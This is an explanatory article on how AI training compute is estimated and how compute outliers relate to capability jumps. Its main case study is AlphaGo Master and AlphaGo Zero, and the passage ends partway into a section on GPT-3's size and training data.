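# Training-compute outliers and notable jumps in AI capability

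## What counts as a compute outlier and as a capability jump

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication, and 1e23 FLOP means 10^23 of them. Since about 2010, the training compute of well-known models has grown roughly fourfold every year. Compute outliers are the few models that used far more than this trend would predict for their date. A capability jump is a case where a system did much better at a task than the earlier trend allowed for, or where informed people at the time thought a breakthrough had happened.

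There is decent reason to expect compute outliers and capability jumps to coincide. Epoch AI, a nonprofit AI research institute, estimates that increases in scale account for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024. Other factors account for the remaining third, so jumps should also happen at ordinary levels of compute. Checking how often the two coincide requires a measure of compute, a trend to compare it with and a way to recognise a jump. All three involve more judgement than the usual logarithmic chart suggests.

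### Estimating training compute

Nearly every model in this history is a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer runs an example through the network to get an output (the forward pass) and then works backwards to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass). Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* shows how to turn this into a count. The forward pass takes about two operations per connection, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter for each example. A language model's examples are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so for such a model

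training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the developer trains on the data more than once, the result is multiplied by the number of passes. For models that use only part of the network for each token, the formula includes only the active part.

The other method starts from the hardware and needs no knowledge of the network:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

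Utilisation is the share of their advertised speed that chips reach in a real run, where they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs. Developers often leave the figure out of their papers, so analysts have to guess it. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it can.

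Epoch AI does both calculations for Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023. The model has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 6 × 7e10 × 2e12 = 8.4e23 FLOP. Meta also reported using 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, whose peak speed is about 312 trillion operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, that comes to 7.7e23 FLOP. The first estimate is about 9 percent higher than the second.

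The two methods usually agree less closely than this, but still well. Where Epoch AI could use both on the same model, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) expected most of their estimates in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* to be right within a factor of about two. To account for that error in their statistics, they multiplied each estimate by a random number between one half and two.

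Compute estimates are much less certain when a developer discloses little. Epoch AI gives each record one of three labels, meant to represent 90 percent intervals: "confident" for a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" for a factor of 10, and "speculative" for a factor of about 31. OpenAI's GPT-4 is labeled speculative because its estimate relies on secondhand reporting about hardware and training time. With a central estimate of 2e25 FLOP, its interval would run from roughly 6e23 to 6e26. The bottom of that range would put GPT-4 below Llama 2-70B in training compute, which seems very unlikely. The label reflects the least certain of compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute estimate may be more accurate than its label suggests. Still, any claim that GPT-4 was "on trend" relies on the middle of a wide range.

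Developers can estimate compute much more accurately because they have the logs. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act describe the same two approaches for companies that have to report training compute, and according to PPC Land the result must be accurate to within 30 percent.

When almost nothing is known about a model, Epoch AI sometimes uses a third kind of estimate, inferring the model's training compute from the compute used to train models with similar scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). This is a reasonable way to fill a gap, but the estimates are useless for testing whether high compute goes with high capability, because they are themselves derived from capability. Epoch AI tells users to exclude such records from that kind of analysis, and the database has a field for filtering them.

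### What the figure leaves out

A training compute figure covers only the final run, which produces the named model. Developers normally train many trial versions first, and Epoch AI recommends leaving those out, partly on principle and partly because papers seldom report them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax. Their share of computing operations is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Either way, a company could spend extraordinary sums on finding a better method, train the final model at an ordinary scale, and not count as a compute outlier.

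Epoch AI's documentation is less clear about how it counts later training stages. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Post-training is the later training, such as learning from human ratings or checked answers, that shapes how a pretrained model behaves. One page of the documentation puts the compute for fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model) in a separate column. Another, the guide to the database's fields, defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, and the separate column has entries for only 260 models. This hardly matters for most of the period. Epoch AI, writing with a policy group from Google DeepMind, notes that pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. For recent models that rely heavily on post-training, an estimate that counts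 only pretraining could miss a good part of the total.

### The database of notable models

Most of the compute figures in this history come from Epoch AI's public database, which began as the dataset of Sevilla and colleagues. It had 123 systems in 2022 and now has more than 3,500. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* gives a count of 3,545 on 13 June 2026, and the guide to the database's fields gives 3,731.

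Those totals exaggerate the growth. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the documentation widened in July 2025 from notable models to every model on record. The 123 systems counted in 2022 were all "milestone" systems, so they should be compared with the 1,128 models now flagged as "notable". Only 1,429 of the 3,731 records, or 38 percent, can be used to study compute, because the rest have no estimate of it. For notable models released from 2010 onwards, Epoch AI had 98 estimates in 2022 and 333 by May 2024.

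A model becomes notable by meeting any one of several criteria. Epoch AI currently lists

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time on a recognised task;
- comparable historical significance;
- the judgement of Epoch AI's staff that the model is as notable as the others.

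The inclusion rules have changed over time. Sevilla and colleagues used a threshold of 1,000 citations and had no cost criterion. They relied on their own judgement for models from 2020 onwards, which had not had time to collect citations. The overview page of Epoch AI's database still gives the 1,000 figure, so anyone repeating an old count should check which rule applied. The present rules include an expensive run regardless of its performance, but a cheap one only if it achieved something or attracted attention. This will distort any simple count of how often large runs succeed.

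Coverage is also uneven. Epoch AI describes it as most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, fair for 2010 to 2018, and sparse before 2010, with 215 models from that period. The trend used to judge whether a 2012 model is an outlier is therefore based on far fewer data points than the trend for a 2022 model.

### The z-score method

Sevilla and colleagues saw a group of very large models on their chart from late 2015 onwards, and they wanted a rule for separating them from the rest. They used a z-score. Take the logarithm of a model's training compute, because compute varies by factors more than by amounts. Then compare it with the logarithms for models published around the same time:

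z = (log C − m) / s

Here C is the model's training compute, m is the average of log C among the models near it in time, and s is the standard deviation of those values, which measures their spread. A z-score of 1 means the model's log C is one standard deviation above that average. The paper labels models after 2016 as "large-scale" if they score 0.76 or more. It excludes models that score below −2, which often came from fields new to machine learning, such as poker.

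A threshold of 0.76 is very low by ordinary statistical standards. If the logarithms of training compute followed a bell curve, about 22 percent of all models would exceed it. In the paper's sample for 2016 to 2022, 20 of 83 did. The researchers first looked at the chart and decided by eye which models belonged to the large group, then chose this unusual figure because it picked out those models automatically. They acknowledge this and add that they are "not confident in the distinction" between large-scale and regular-scale models.

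The method is still useful, but these problems mean its threshold can't serve as evidence that a separate class of giant models exists. In the paper's check with lower thresholds, the large-scale group grows from 20 models to 26 at 0.6 and to 32 at 0.54, while its doubling time rises only from 10.3 months to 10.7 and then 11.6. The choice of threshold therefore has little effect on estimates of how fast the biggest models were growing, but it matters more when judging whether a particular model was an outlier, because lowering it can expand the group by 60 percent. The researchers thought several well-known systems could reasonably go on either side of the line, including the language models Megatron-LM, T5-3B and Turing NLG, the game player OpenAI Five and the image generator DALL-E.

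The time window is uncertain too. The paper's description of its method gives a window of 1.5 years on either side of a model's publication, but its table of definitions gives 2 years. In a 2024 retrospective, Epoch AI described a "2 year period window", which could mean a year on either side. For a model near the threshold, the choice of window can determine whether it counts as an outlier. If the window extends forward as well as back, as the wording implies, nobody can compute a model's final z-score on the day of its release.

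Three models can illustrate how the score is calculated, though a real calculation would use dozens. The base-10 logarithms of training compute are 25.70 for Gemini Ultra (Google DeepMind, December 2023, 5e25 FLOP), 25.30 for GPT-4 (March 2023, 2e25) and 23.92 for Llama 2-70B (July 2023, 8.4e23). Their average is 24.97 and their standard deviation is 0.76. Gemini Ultra's score is (25.70 − 24.97) / 0.76, or about 0.95, and GPT-4's is 0.43. Under the 2022 rule, whose threshold is coincidentally also 0.76, Gemini Ultra would be large-scale and GPT-4 would not.

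Adding two imaginary small models from the same year, each with 1e22 FLOP, lowers the average to 23.78 and raises the standard deviation to 1.57. GPT-4's z-score more than doubles to 0.96, although GPT-4 itself hasn't changed, because the score depends on which other models are included. In a database, that depends on which small models somebody thought worth recording.

### Growth lines and the ten largest

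An alternative is to fit a straight line to log compute against time and measure how far above it a model sits. The result is a factor, such as "20 times the trend", which is easier to grasp than a number of standard deviations. The line also allows for steady growth within the comparison window, while the z-score compares models from the start and end of the window with the same average.

The line depends on which models and years are used to fit it, and a few extreme points can change its slope. For example, including just two Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, lowers Epoch AI's estimate of recent growth among the largest models from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year.

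It isn't settled whether training compute has followed one trend or two. Sevilla and colleagues preferred two. In the main trend, compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2010. The second trend began in late 2015 at 100 to 1,000 times more compute and doubled about every 10 months, which they attributed to large corporations with larger training budgets. On that reading, a giant model from 2019 is an outlier from the main trend but normal for the second. They also considered a single trend that slowed after 2017, and called the matter open to interpretation.

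By 2024 Epoch AI had stopped using the z-score to define the top of the field. It now counts a model as a frontier model if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. This definition is simpler, less sensitive to outliers and to low-compute models, and closer to what the researchers intuitively meant by the frontier. For 2010 to May 2024, the old definition gives growth of 3.7 times a year among the largest models, and the new one gives 5.3. The exact cut-off matters much less. Any cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 gives between 5.15 and 5.44, so the estimate changes little whether the frontier is the top 5, as in the Epoch AI guide to the fields, or the top 10, as in the Epoch AI overview.

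The top-ten flag doesn't help find outliers, though, because it is based only on rank. The largest model ranks first whether it is 10 percent or 10 times larger than the next.

### Growth rates, and why a record run need not be an outlier

Epoch AI puts recent growth in training compute at 4 to 5 times a year. The figure depends on which models are included, as the table shows. The last column shows the calculated rise in the trend over a year and a half.

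| Models counted | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Rise in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7 to 4.6) | 8× |
| Frontier models (ten largest at release) | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9 to 5.7) | 12× |
| Frontier models, without the two AlphaGo systems | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6 to 4.9) | 9× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× (7.4 to 12.2) | 29× |
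| Ten largest language models | about mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1 to 7.3) | 11× |

The 9.5 stands out because language models started small and caught up with the largest systems of other kinds around 2020. Since then, their training compute has grown at a similar rate to that of other systems. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90 percent interval: 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months.

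With growth this fast, record runs, meaning those larger than every earlier run, are routine. If the frontier rises fivefold a year and nobody has set a record for 18 months, the next record can be 11 times the size of the last and still be exactly on trend. For much of this period, a model trained with ten times more compute than any before it could as easily have been on trend as an outlier.

For example, GPT-4 used an estimated 2e25 FLOP, nearly 70 times as much as its predecessor GPT-3, which was released in late May 2020 and took about 3e23. Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3 to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Fourfold growth a year would reach 1e25 by then, and fivefold growth would reach 3e25, so GPT-4 falls between the two projections. Gemini Ultra, at 5e25 in December 2023, also falls between its two projections of 4e25 and 8e25, although the toy z-score above flagged it as large-scale.

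This comparison involves some hindsight, because the growth rates of 4 and 5 times a year come partly from models released after GPT-3. An observer in June 2020 would have found growth of 3.2 times a year for all notable models and 6.9 times for frontier models. If we extrapolate from GPT-3, GPT-4 used about two and a half times as much compute as the slower rate predicts, and less than a third of what the faster rate predicts. Neither gap means much, given the uncertainty in the estimate of GPT-4's compute. But someone could have used one of these defensible trends to call GPT-4 surprisingly large, or the other to call it surprisingly small.

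### The five tests

Since no single definition settles the matter, every case gets the same three compute tests and two capability tests:

1. Distance from trend: the model's training compute divided by the value of the growth line at its release date, with a line fitted to earlier models where one exists.
2. Overall record: its training compute divided by that of the largest earlier run of any kind.
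3. Field record: its training compute divided by that of the largest earlier run in its own field, such as language, vision or games.
4. Benchmark gain: how far its results exceed what the earlier trend on the same task would have predicted.
5. Recognition: whether informed people at the time treated it as a breakthrough.

There are three compute tests because they can disagree. A language model can use far more compute than every earlier language model but only slightly more than the largest game-playing system. Some fields also have no usable trend. For 13 game-playing systems between 2009 and 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an interval from −4.1 to 35.5 months. A negative doubling time would mean that compute was shrinking. For a system in such a field, the field record is more informative than the distance from the field's trend line.

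Small ratios deserve little weight. If two estimates are each accurate to within a factor of two, the ratio between them could be wrong by as much as a factor of four, so a run that appears to have used 1.5 times the compute of the previous record may not have been a record. Ordinary estimation error can't explain a ratio of 10 or more, though the error on a speculative entry sometimes can.

All three tests use raw training compute rather than effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for how much more efficient training methods have become. Effective compute is sensible for forecasting, but using it to test whether compute explains a jump would beg the question, because a clever new method would count as additional compute.

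A model's benchmark gain is measured against the trend in the best results from the years before it, extended to its release date. Expressing the difference in years of earlier progress helps, because ten percentage points may take a decade on one benchmark and three months on another. Scores also have a ceiling, and near it a small gain in points may mean a large proportional cut in errors.

The choice of baseline matters as much for capability jumps as it does for compute outliers. According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month. These are language models trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of thought before they answer. Models without that training have improved by 6 points a year.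 A model that beats the previous year's best by 12 points is therefore slightly below the frontier trend, but has made two years of progress at the rate of models without reasoning training.

The benchmark's own history is a cruder yardstick than a scaling law, but it does not assume the relationship between compute and capability that is under examination. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a model's error falls as developers add compute, parameters and data. Such laws can predict benchmark results fairly well within one family of models, but Epoch AI notes that the prediction weakens when architecture, data and training methods differ, as they do between one landmark model and the next.

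If a benchmark gain alone counted as a capability jump, too many cases would qualify. Sevilla and colleagues point out that drastic improvements over previous results are not rare in machine learning, and most go unnoticed outside their specialty. A jump must therefore also have been recognised at the time, as shown by what competition organisers, rival researchers and well-informed journalists wrote in the weeks and months after the release. Later citation counts and anniversary articles don't qualify, because a model can come to be seen as a landmark only in retrospect.

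Recognition is also biased toward companies that can pay for the largest runs, because those companies can stage public matches and publicize their results. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that media attention might have justified the extreme cost of AlphaGo Zero and of AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. If so, some of the agreement between compute and recognition comes from publicity that developers sought by paying for large runs.

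## AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the clearest outliers

Google's AI company DeepMind built the AlphaGo programs to play Go, a board game in which two players place stones to compete for territory. The training compute for two of these programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, was far above almost any trend line for 2017. It is less clear that they brought the jump in capability, because AlphaGo's most famous match took place in March 2016, months before either program appeared.

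*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports Elo ratings for four versions of AlphaGo from an internal tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. Elo ratings are calculated from match results, and a 200-point lead means a 75 percent chance of winning. In the table, GPUs are graphics processors and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

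| Version | Best-known results | Elo | Chips used in play | Human games in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 online against top professionals, around New Year 2017; 3–0 against world number one Ke Jie, May 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | Yes |
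| AlphaGo Zero | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee and 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, published October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | No |

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Go has far too many possible continuations for a program to check them all. AlphaGo Zero narrows them down with a single neural network that takes in the board position and its recent history. The network gives a probability for each possible move, written p, and a value v, its estimate of who will win. A search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then uses both outputs to look ahead. Training repeats the following steps:

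1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play that has looked good so far, or that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position once.
2. The program counts how often the search tried each move and turns the counts into a new set of probabilities, π. These usually pick much stronger moves than p does, because they include the lookahead.
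3. The program plays both sides of the game this way to the end, and the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 percent of them, it takes over the job of generating games.

In step 4, training minimises this quantity:

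loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared difference penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and the logarithm penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, small so that the network doesn't fit its training games too closely. Search improves the network's moves, the network learns to imitate the better moves, and the next search starts from a stronger network.

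Earlier versions of AlphaGo used separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions, and their training began with human games. AlphaGo Zero used one network for both tasks and began with random play. AlphaGo Master had Zero's network design and learning algorithm, but DeepMind first trained it on human games and kept some hand-designed inputs.

Most of AlphaGo Zero's training compute went into generating games. In its longest run, which lasted about 40 days, it played 29 million games against itself. If a game lasts 200 moves, with about 1,600 network evaluations per move, the run required about 9 trillion evaluations. The network learned from 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or about 6 billion positions. Learning from a position takes about three times as much computation as evaluating one, so generating the games took nearly 500 times as much compute as learning from them.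 Its successor AlphaZero, which also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, also used most of its hardware to generate games, with 5,000 TPUs for that task and 64 newer ones for training the networks.

AlphaGo Zero had to produce its own training examples, and the compute used to produce them is part of its training compute. A language model, by contrast, learns from text that people have already written, so producing that text adds nothing to its training compute.

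### More than ten times any earlier run

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, Epoch AI, 2024) identifies AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first two models above 1e23 FLOP. Both used more than ten times the compute of any model before them. In the 2022 version of the database, Master used about 22 times as much as the largest earlier model, and Zero used about twice as much as Master.

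The absolute figures are less certain. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, first published in 2018, puts Google's 2016 neural translation system at 6.9e21 FLOP. If that was the previous record, as its size suggests, Master used about 1.5e23 FLOP and Zero about 3e23. But OpenAI also estimated that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet used about 5e17 FLOP, which would put Zero at 1.5e23. A twofold difference is normal for such estimates, but here it determines whether GPT-3 later used more compute than AlphaGo Zero.

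AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero remain clear outliers. The trend line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to 20 models from 2010 to 2016 ends at 3e18 FLOP and doubles every 5.3 months. Extended by a year, it reaches only about 1.4e19 FLOP in January 2017, and Master used roughly 10,000 times that. Zero, in October 2017, used between 3,000 and 6,000 times the trend value, depending on which estimate of its compute is right. Twenty models is a small sample, but no plausible correction to the trend would remove gaps this large.

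The two programs should count as one event on the record tests. Master used an estimated 22 times as much training compute as the largest earlier run, and at least 22 times as much as the largest earlier game-playing system. That gap is well outside the error of the estimates. Zero's estimated compute is only about twice Master's, a difference that could be estimation error.

### The jump came before the largest runs

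Informed people treated AlphaGo as a breakthrough well before Master existed. DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui in January 2016, and the president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength." AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol that March. If Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier model, the program that beat Lee used at most a twenty-second of Master's compute.

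The program that played Lee Sedol may also have used an unusually large amount of training compute. Sevilla and colleagues start their separate trend for large-scale models with AlphaGo in late 2015. The line they fitted to that group starts at 4e21 FLOP, more than 1,000 times the level their line for 2010 to 2016 had reached. This figure is the start of a fitted line rather than an estimate for AlphaGo itself, so it is weak evidence of how far above trend the early versions were. A reasonable reading is that the breakthrough came with a large run, and DeepMind then scaled up a project that had already succeeded.

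The Elo ratings also support this. From the Fan Hui match to the Lee Sedol match, AlphaGo gained 595 points in five months, or about 119 a month. From the Lee Sedol match to Master's online games, it gained 1,119 points in a little under ten months, or about 117 a month. Master was therefore on trend for AlphaGo, though it was an enormous advance over earlier Go programs. AlphaGo Zero then added 327 points in the nine or ten months to its publication, a much slower pace. Two intervals make a very short trend, though, and a point of Elo may be harder to gain at the top of the scale.

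DeepMind trained two versions of AlphaGo Zero, which gives another way to separate the breakthrough from the compute. One trained for three days, with a network of 20 blocks (groups of layers) and 4.9 million games of self-play, and beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. The other trained for 40 days, with 40 blocks and 29 million games, and reached the 5,185 rating and the 89–11 score against Master. It played about six times as many games, and each evaluation took about twice as much compute, so its training used roughly 12 times as much compute in total.

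The three-day version overtook AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat Lee Sedol, after 36 hours. If it generated games at a steady rate, it needed only about a twenty-fourth of the 40-day run's compute to do so, or between 6e21 and 1.3e22 FLOP. That is about one to two times what the translation system used in 2016. So the new method could reach champion level with a run that was large for its time but hardly unprecedented. The rest of the 40-day run's compute went into reaching a level far beyond any human player.

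Better network design explains part of the improvement. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of self-play games, combining the old and new designs in different ways. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's layers with a residual network, in which information can skip past layers, added over 600 Elo points. Merging AlphaGo Lee's two networks into one added about another 600. Together, these gains slightly exceed the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, but they may not carry over exactly because the games came from AlphaGo Zero after three days of training.

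*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), DeepMind's announcement, likewise credits the change of algorithm above all for making the system more powerful and efficient. As the system's developers, Silver and Hassabis had an obvious interest in that explanation, but the 36-hour result and the network comparison both support it.

### Brundage's argument about hardware

Some observers thought even the 2016 result was less surprising than it looked. The policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the Lee Sedol match began, that people should adjust for hardware, data and effort before judging how sudden AlphaGo's progress was.

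Hardware was Brundage's main example. AlphaGo's largest configuration used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. The Go program Crazy Stone used no GPUs, and he found no other Go program running on more than about 36 CPUs. Facebook's program used up to 64 GPUs, but only 8 CPUs. With 48 CPUs and one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, another leading program. Adding hardware raised its Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, which Brundage described as the difference between amateur and professional play.

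Historical charts of Go strength have the same problem. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* includes both a November 2014 event that used two-core laptops and AlphaGo's October 2015 match, for which DeepMind used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. A trend line through those games reflects both better programs and more powerful hardware.

Brundage also pointed out that 15 to 20 people had worked on AlphaGo, many more than on earlier Go programs, and that they had a large collection of human games. The timing was also less unexpected than many people said. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted superhuman play within four years. Brundage counted that forecast as one year off, though he acknowledged that progress had slowed in between and that a later forecast would probably have been more pessimistic.

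Finally, he made his own prediction by extrapolating DeepMind's results with different amounts of hardware from two seconds of calculation per move to about five minutes. Even with no improvement in the algorithm, this gave an Elo of around 3,500, roughly Lee Sedol's level. AlphaGo's 4–1 win was consistent with that forecast but doesn't confirm it, because DeepMind had also improved the program since October.

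All of this concerns the hardware AlphaGo used to play, which is separate from training compute. Later versions soon used less hardware to play but much more compute to train. AlphaGo Lee played on 48 TPUs, while Master and Zero played on four and were much stronger. Brundage's argument is therefore good evidence that computing power of some kind explained much of the 2016 jump, but we can't use it to work out how much of that was training compute.

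His article did raise a question that AlphaGo Zero later answered. He wrote that training AlphaGo entirely through self-play would be more impressive, and that until someone did it, nobody could know how far the program depended on human games. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network with Zero's design on human games. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught version could beat it within 24 hours of training. The best case for calling AlphaGo Zero a breakthrough in its own right is that it did not need human games.

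### What the replications needed

Other groups soon rebuilt AlphaGo Zero from DeepMind's description. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists Leela Zero, Tencent's PhoenixGo and OpenGo, which Facebook built with its ELF game-research software. According to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), OpenGo reached superhuman strength after two weeks on 2,000 GPUs and beat professional players. That is 672,000 GPU-hours, about 40 percent of the chip-hours Meta later reported for Llama 2-70B, though OpenGo used older chips. Leela Zero relied on GPU time donated by volunteers.

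KataGo, another open-source program, reduced the training compute much further. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) claims about 50 times the learning efficiency of ELF OpenGo. In 400-game matches on a single GPU, KataGo won 246 games against ELF at one setting and 254 at another, a lead of 80 to 100 Elo points. If the full saving applied to GPU time, 40 GPUs could have done the two weeks of training for which Facebook used 2,000.

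The factor of 50 compares how many times each program ran its network during self-play, and the paper had to estimate ELF's count from average game length. The strength ratings behind this figure also give both programs the same number of search steps, regardless of how much GPU time each step takes. Even so, the match results show that the program that ran its network fewer times was at least as strong. A similar comparison with Leela Zero is harder to interpret because Leela Zero was trained partly on games played by stronger ELF networks.

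In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level a year later with an eighth of the compute. OpenAI suggests that developers may often use a lot of compute to obtain a new capability and then learn to reproduce it with much less.

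These results show that superhuman Go did not require 1e23 FLOP, but not that DeepMind could have achieved it with as little compute in 2017. Later developers knew that the method worked and had a published description of it, so they could focus on improving it. DeepMind had to find out whether a program could learn Go from scratch, and a large compute budget made it less important to get every detail right.

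### Later game-playing systems

As of April 2024, no later game-playing system in Epoch AI's data had reached this scale. Rahman and colleagues note that the next model of similar scale was Google's chatbot Meena in 2020, and that after it the largest models were language models.

A shortage of difficult games doesn't explain this. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero and $12 million for AlphaStar. OpenAI Five is a borderline case for their large-scale group, and OpenAI surpassed it three months later with a rerun that needed only a fifth of the compute.

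So AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence of how much compute game-playing systems generally needed. Sevilla and colleagues wondered whether AlphaGo was unique because of the milestone it was pursuing, and the lack of successors at that scale makes this more plausible.

### How two points bend a trend line

AlphaGo Zero has had a large influence on estimates of how fast training compute grows. In 2018, OpenAI analyzed systems up to AlphaGo Zero and found that training compute was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI cautioned against being confident that the trend would stop in the short term. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that developers would soon be unable to afford such growth.

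If OpenAI's trend had continued from its own estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of March 2023 would have used about 4e28 FLOP. GPT-4, released that month, used about a two-thousandth of that. By contrast, Sevilla and colleagues report that Alex Lyzhov, who started with AlphaGo Zero, found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. Ending a series with AlphaGo Zero made growth look very fast, while starting with it made growth look very slow.

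AlphaGo Zero is unremarkable on a trend line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to seven large-scale models, from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaZero. Training compute doubles every three months along this line, which accounts for 95 percent of the variation. But much of that regularity probably comes from a single company scaling up one project.

Epoch AI had the same difficulty with its 2024 estimates for frontier models, meaning those among the ten largest when they were released. The table shows annual growth with 90 percent intervals. The last two rows give growth after a break in the trend, which is in 2018 in Epoch AI's best fits.

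| Type of fit | With Master and Zero | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| One steady trend, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9 to 5.7) | 5.3× (4.9 to 5.7) |
| Growth changes at the break | 3.3× (2.8 to 4.1) | 4.2× (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Growth changes and the level can jump | 4.4× (3.7 to 5.3) | 4.8× (3.8 to 6.0) |

The two programs barely affect a single trend fitted to the whole period, because they fall near the middle of it. They matter when the fit allows the growth rate to change in 2018, because they raise the end of the earlier segment and the start of the later one. Over five years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies compute by about 390, while growth of 4.2 times a year multiplies it by about 1,300.

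The estimated date of the break is also suspect. With the two programs included, its 90 percent interval ends in January 2018, three months after AlphaGo Zero came out. Without them, it extends to August 2019. Epoch AI still finds strong evidence of a slowdown without the two programs, so the slowdown isn't an artifact of including them, but including them makes it look sharper and more precisely dated than it was.

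For 2016 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues count seven record-setting models with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included and nine without them. Removing the two programs adds four models that used less compute than they did but would otherwise have set records when they appeared. The paper's table gives a doubling time among record-setters of 8.5 months with the programs and 7.5 months without them, though its text gives a full year for the trend that includes them. The trend fits the data much better without the programs, accounting for 93 percent of the variation instead of 66 percent.

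Epoch AI gives two reasons for leaving Master and Zero out of its preferred estimate. Both models are unusual examples of modern machine learning, since most of their compute went into simulating games to produce data, and they distort the trend on their own. The first reason is the better one, although it has weakened now that reasoning models also learn by reinforcement learning from output they generate themselves. The second reason would justify removing any inconvenient point, and removing models because they lie far from a line guarantees that the remaining models lie close to it.

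Whether to include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in a trend depends on what the trend is for. An estimate of how quickly typical frontier developers expand their training runs should exclude them, because they reflect one company's decision about one project. But they belong in an estimate of how far above the trend a single determined company might go, since in 2017 one company used more than ten times the compute of the largest previous run.

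## GPT-3, an outlier among language models

OpenAI published GPT-3 in late May 2020, 31 months after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 is a better test of the effect of compute than AlphaGo because OpenAI kept nearly the whole design of GPT-2, its 2019 model, and made it much larger. DeepMind changed its network design and learning method while adding compute.

### Size, data and compute

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens. The usual formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives about 3.15e23 FLOP. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which OpenAI filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from books, Wikipedia and a smaller collection of web pages. OpenAI sampled the better sources more often,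 so training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

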